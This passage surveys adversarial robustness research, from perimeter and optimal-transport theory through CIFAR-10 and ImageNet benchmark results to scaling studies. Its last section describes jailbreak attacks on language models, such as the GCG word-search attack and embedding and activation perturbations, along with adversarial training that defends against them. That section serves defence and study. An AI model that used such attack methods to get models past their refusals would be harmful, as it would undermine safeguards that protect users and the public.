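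The perimeter is the geometric counterpart of the norm penalty on an SVM, and the identity holds for every ε and every way of measuring distance. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that, under some conditions, as ε shrinks to zero the solutions approach a classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter among those with the lowest possible ordinary error.

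The identity is less informative for a finite training set. If examples of different classes are more than 2ε apart, an unrestricted classifier can assign each example's label to the whole ball of radius ε around it. The worst-case training error is then zero, however long the boundary is in the empty space between examples.

Bungert and colleagues also make the problem convex by replacing the region A with a function u with values between 0 and 1, and the perimeter with a matching penalty called the total variation. The points where an optimal u exceeds a suitable threshold form an optimal region. Since u(x) can also serve as the probability of predicting the positive class, randomising does not lower the worst-case error for two classes when the classifier is unrestricted. Randomising helped in the game with two classifiers because the list of classifiers was short, and it helps in the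 model of Pinot and colleagues because of the adversary's penalty.

With three classes, randomising can help even an unrestricted learner. Suppose each class sits at a different corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and the adversary can move examples by up to 1.1. It can then move examples from any two classes to the same point, but not examples from all three. A deterministic classifier has to pick one label at each shared point, so the adversary can cause errors on at least two of the three classes, and the worst-case error is at least two thirds. A classifier that guesses evenly between the two possible classes at these points reduces the worst-case error to one half.

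### Slopes of the perimeter penalty

Minimising the convex version requires the slopes of the total variation, but Danskin's theorem gives no single gradient where several attacks tie for worst. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) describes all the possible slopes, called subgradients.

The penalty can be written as a maximum over random walks. Each random walk is a randomised attack that moves every input to a destination drawn from a probability distribution over points within ε of it. Each slope of the penalty measures how much probability of each class a worst attack moves into and out of every location. If such an attack moves many negative examples to one location, for instance, the learner can reduce the penalty by lowering u there.

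For continuous functions u that vanish far from the data, Bungert and Schmitt prove that a worst random walk always exists and that the worst walks give every slope. For functions that are only bounded, usually no walk attains the maximum, and they can describe the slopes only as limits. Similar formulas led to reliable image-denoising algorithms that update the image and a dual variable in turn. The new result could support such an algorithm for adversarial training but does not yet provide one.

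### How much the worst-case error depends on the sample

The learner only sees a sample, so the lowest worst-case risk it computes varies from sample to sample. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (September 2026), Kim and Kwon prove two central limit theorems for this variation. Their proofs use optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance, rather than the perimeter identity. The theorems allow any randomised classifier and any number of classes.

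The first theorem is that, for large n, the computed risk is approximately normally distributed around its own average, with a spread proportional to 1/√n. Four times as many examples halve the spread. However, that average may differ from the true risk. The second theorem removes this bias by adding random noise to the inputs, but it then applies to the risk for the noisy data. Both theorems require a dual problem to have a unique solution. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports, apart from a degenerate case.

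Neither theorem covers the usual adversary with a hard limit of ε. They require a smoothly rising cost for each move, such as (distance/ε)², because under a hard limit a tiny change in the data can cause a large jump in the risk. For example, suppose three equally likely classes sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the adversary can move each by up to 1 in the ℓ1 norm. All three can meet at the origin, so the lowest worst-case error is two thirds. If the third class moves left by any amount, however small, it can no longer meet the others, and the error drops to one third.

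With a smooth cost, Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse a classifier trained on a sample of n points can be than the best possible one. The bound is proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution. With d ≥ 3 features, its average shrinks like n^(−1/d), which is almost as slow as the rate for a Wasserstein ball that must contain the true distribution.

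## How robust are adversarially trained networks, and what does it cost?

A network's measured robustness depends on the attack, so results from different papers are hard to compare. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every network with the same set of attacks. The table shows some of its results for CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Training | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
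|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | – | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| PGD, stopped early | 2020 | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| larger network, tuned settings | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million better synthetic images | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The last network still led the leaderboard in April 2026. It trained on 6,000 synthetic images for every image in CIFAR-10's training set, and this training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Outside the leaderboard, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) has since reached 75.0%, also with synthetic images.

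On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, the best network has 78.6% clean and 59.7% robust accuracy. In 2019, a smaller network had 62.6% and 29.2%. Little of this progress came from extra images. Only one of the 30 robust ImageNet networks counted in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used any.

### How AutoAttack tests a network

The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance:

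- a version of PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls
- the same attack with a loss based on a ratio of differences between class scores
- a search for the closest input that the network misclassifies
- a random search that recolours square patches and looks only at the network's outputs

The second and fourth attacks help against gradient masking. Scaling up all the scores can hide the gradient of the usual loss, but it doesn't change the ratio in the second attack. The fourth attack doesn't use gradients.

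An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail on it. The *RobustBench* documentation (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) gives an example with 50 images, 46 of which a network from 2019 classifies correctly. Plain PGD fools the network on 17 of those 46. AutoAttack's first attack fools it on 19 and its second on one more, which leaves 26 of the 50 images, a robust accuracy of 52%.

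Both robustness and improvements in it can look larger under a weaker attack. The module that Gonçalves and colleagues added to a small network raised its accuracy by 9.5 points under a 20-step PGD attack, but by 3.0 points under AutoAttack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with a single-step method had an accuracy of 51.3% under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

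AutoAttack can miss harmful changes too, so its result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. RobustBench generally excludes defences that have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimisation loop on each input, because these often obstruct attacks without making the network more robust. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a particular defence. One such attack lowered a network's score from 71.3% to 64.2%. MeanSparse, an add-on to the leading network, had apparently raised its robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%, but another adaptive attack reduced the figure to 73.1%, slightly below that of the original network.

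### The loss of accuracy on clean images

Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinarily trained ones. Where figures were available for exactly the same architecture, the robust networks' clean accuracy was on average 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, both at 8/255. On ImageNet it was 8.5 points lower.

These averages include many old networks. The leading CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network in the table, though it is much larger and was trained on far more images. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%, 5.8 points above the leading network.

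In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Dimitris Tsipras and co-workers describe data for which some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. One reliable feature equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, with a probability of, say, 95%, and equals −y otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak features, each normally distributed with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time, but the sum of all 10,000 has mean 300y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

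An adversary who may change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The sign of their sum is then correct only 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature barely moves, so a classifier that uses it alone is correct 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No other classifier can have both the higher clean accuracy and the robustness. After the attack, 95% of positive examples have a reliable feature of +1 and weak features that look negative. The 5% of unaltered negative examples whose reliable feature is wrong look exactly the same. A classifier that labels such inputs negative gets those few clean examples right but nearly all attacked positive examples wrong. Tsipras and co-workers prove that, with these numbers, robust accuracy is at most 19 times the clean error, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

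The artificial data in Balcan and colleagues' experiment had the same structure, and the robustly trained model there also stopped using the weak features and lost the accuracy they added.

### Do real images force the trade-off?

In this example, the adversary can make many members of one class look like members of the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yao-Yuan Yang and co-workers (2020) checked whether this is also possible with real images. Any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than twice the usual limit on the adversary's change to each pixel value, 8/255 or about 0.031, so some classifier labels all the training images correctly under every allowed attack.

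This shows only that such a classifier exists for the collected images. It may be hard to learn and may be wrong on new images.

Part of the loss in clean accuracy seems to come from the way networks are trained. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified training images whose predicted class could be flipped by a change of at most 0.8/255. Training with much smaller changes to these images improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness. Using smaller changes on the other images instead made the network much less robust.

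TRADES lets the learner choose how much accuracy to give up. Hongyang Zhang and co-workers proposed it in 2019. One of them was Laurent El Ghaoui, who had worked on robust least squares two decades earlier. They split the robust error in the same way as the perimeter identity does, into the ordinary error and a boundary error, the share of examples that the classifier gets right but an allowed change can flip. For the TRADES network on the leaderboard, the ordinary error is 15.1% and the boundary error 31.8%, which add up to 46.9%. Training gives each part its own term:

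minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ [L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + β max over δ in S of D(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢ + δ))]

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and D measures how much two such lists differ. The second term doesn't involve the label, so it penalises any change in the prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. In the original experiments, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.1% to 56.6%.

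### Why robust training needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) shows that a robust classifier can need many more examples than an ordinary one. In the paper's model, an example with label y is a vector of d features with mean yθ\* and independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in each feature.

Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ\* is 1, and σ is 5. The learner multiplies each of the n training examples by its label and averages the results to get the weights w. Each weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 5/√n. With a single example, the noise is five times the signal, but it mostly cancels out over 10,000 features, so sign(w·x) is almost always correct.

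An adversary who may change each feature by 0.5 can lower the margin by 0.5‖w‖₁. A noisy weight adds to that norm whatever its sign, so the noise doesn't cancel.

| Training examples | Average margin | Loss of margin under attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,800 | over 99.9% | about 29% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

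One example is enough for ordinary accuracy as long as σ² is small compared with √d. Robust accuracy requires σ²/n, the variance of the noise in each weight, to be below a fixed level, so if σ² grows in proportion to √d, the number of examples must too. With 160,000 features and σ = 10, the ordinary classifier still needs only one example, but the robust one needs 40 to do as well as it did with 10 before. Schmidt and co-workers proved that every learning method needs at least on the order of √d/log d examples, so none can do much better.

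The extra examples don't all need labels. Wang and colleagues prove that about √d unlabelled examples can close the gap in this model, because the learner can first train an ordinary classifier and then use it to label them.

### Robust overfitting and synthetic images

Real networks also show signs of being trained on too few examples. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter (2020) documented robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then falls on test images.

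Robust overfitting still affects recent methods. When Yan and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network with SGD, its robust accuracy fell from 44.1% at its best point to 37.2% at the end of training, while its clean accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.5%. On ImageNet, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell from 22.2% to 8.4% for a network trained against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks.

Rice and co-workers recommended stopping training when robust accuracy on separate validation images peaks. They found that this rule matched nearly all the gains reported for newer training methods over PGD training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that robust overfitting is also eliminated when the adversary tries to cause a misclassification directly instead of raising the training loss.

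Training on more images also improves robustness, even when the images are artificial. Researchers train a generative model on CIFAR-10 and add its output to the training set. The quality of these images matters as well as their number. One network design on the leaderboard reached 63.4% robust accuracy with 100 million images from a 2021 generator, and 67.3% in 2023 with 20 million images from a better generator, although other training settings also differed.

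It isn't obvious why this works, since a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 adds no new observations of the world. A plausible reason is that a network can't memorise millions of different images as easily as 50,000 repeated ones.

### How far can scale go?

The leading CIFAR-10 network comes from a study of scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They fitted the loss with a formula that, for perfect synthetic images, is

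A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains.

With good synthetic images, the number of parameters (N) and the number of training images (D) should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 70.7% robust accuracy, was too large for its training set. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.6%.

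The fitted formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network needed. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and better training methods could change these estimates.

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether people could do better on the same test. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions of these 2,629 images. The researchers judged 727 of them invalid because too few of the four recognised the original class. In some, the object had become unclear, while others seemed to show a different class, such as a horse that now looked like another animal.

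If people correctly classified every image that the network did, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. The study is small, but it suggests that part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. It also limits the argument based on distances between CIFAR-10 images, since an altered image can look like another class without being close to any real example of it.

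Robust networks still classify images very differently from people. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and searched for images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real images of one class varied in roughly 10 to 20. Many of the images look like noise to a person. Across 18 networks, the images tended to vary in fewer directions when the network was more robust, but even for the most robust network they varied in far more directions than real images do. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network can't become robust without reducing the number of directions. The correlation across networks doesn't prove this, but it fits their simple geometric model.

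### Attacks outside the uncertainty set

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against changes outside S, such as larger changes or changes measured in another norm. The table shows how a small CIFAR-10 network trained by Yan and colleagues performed against changes of up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm or 12 in the ℓ1 norm.

| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
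| ℓ∞ | 78.6% | 45.8% | 58.2% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| ℓ2 | 87.6% | 25.9% | 65.5% | 25.0% | 20.5% |
| ℓ1 | 84.1% | 17.1% | 59.2% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 79.2% | 40.8% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 40.4% |

An ℓ1 limit of 12 lets an attacker change a dozen of the image's 3,072 colour values from one extreme to the other, which an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 doesn't allow. Linear classifiers trained against ℓ∞ attacks are also vulnerable to large changes in a few values, because they tend to rely on a few large weights.

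Adding ℓ1 attacks to the training lowered this network's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 5 points and raised it under ℓ1 attacks by 44. The architecture also matters. A vision transformer trained only against ℓ∞ attacks had 32.6% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, slightly more than its 31.0% under ℓ∞ attacks. Singh, Croce and Hein found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) that starting a network with convolutional layers made it more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks that were not used in training.

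Adversarial training has mixed effects on robustness to natural changes in images. When Croce and colleagues added heavy fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, compared with 22.0% to 38.8% for three adversarially trained networks. A common explanation is that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which fog obscures.

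On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raises the average score over many kinds of corruption, including noise and blur. The ordinary network scores 73.5%, and three adversarially trained ones score between 76.8% and 82.8%. But on ImageNet, an adversarially trained network scores 36.1% and an ordinary one 39.5%.

A more basic objection is that norm balls don't describe real attackers. Justin Gilmer and co-workers (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few attackers have to keep their changes too small to notice. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. A norm ball also excludes harmless changes such as a small rotation, and the invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study show that it includes some changes no classifier should have to withstand. High robust accuracy is therefore good evidence that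 a network resists one precisely defined attack, but much weaker evidence that it is secure in use.

### Language models

Language models can be attacked with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The min-max objective applies directly. The adversary alters a request to make a harmful answer more likely, and the learner adjusts the model so that it still refuses. But text consists of separate words, so the adversary can't move a word slightly along a gradient. It has to try many substitutions instead, which makes training slow.

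*HarmBench* (Mazeika et al., 2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters this way. GCG, an automated word-search attack, succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the similarly sized Llama 2 7B. The training protected the model much less against attacks written in ordinary prose. The model scored 6.0 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.3 for Zephyr, an ordinary model built on the same base.

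Sophie Xhonneux and co-workers (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, made the adversary's problem continuous again. A language model first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their adversary changes these numbers, within a norm ball, by a few gradient steps. One version of the training objective combines two goals:

minimise over θ: (worst-case loss for refusing harmful requests) + (ordinary loss on harmless requests)

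Adversarial training made attacks that used real words much less successful against five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, although the models had trained only on altered embeddings.

Training on altered embeddings resembles training a kernel SVM against changes in feature space, since most altered embeddings don't correspond to any text. But the kernel's ball covers every allowed change to the input, while a jailbreak can add or replace whole words, which can put the prompt outside the ball around the original embeddings. The robustness to real prompts seen in experiments is therefore not guaranteed.

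Xhonneux and co-workers also showed that multiple-choice tests can miss a loss of usefulness. A model may keep its knowledge and still refuse harmless requests that are phrased like harmful ones, so they tested such requests separately.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Abhay Sheshadri and co-workers (2024) moved the attack further into the model by having the adversary change the hidden activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In their tests on Llama 2 7B, training against changes to both the activations and the embeddings reduced GCG's success rate from about 17% to under 1%. The model's score on the conversation test fell from 6.3 to 5.9.

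Success rates for single attacks can make a model look safer than it is. In *MixAT*, Csaba Dékány and co-workers (2025) therefore used a stricter measure, similar to AutoAttack's, under which a model withstands a harmful request only if every attack fails. By this measure, at least one attack succeeded on more than half of the requests against earlier defences. Training on reworded requests with altered embeddings reduced this share to less than 20%.
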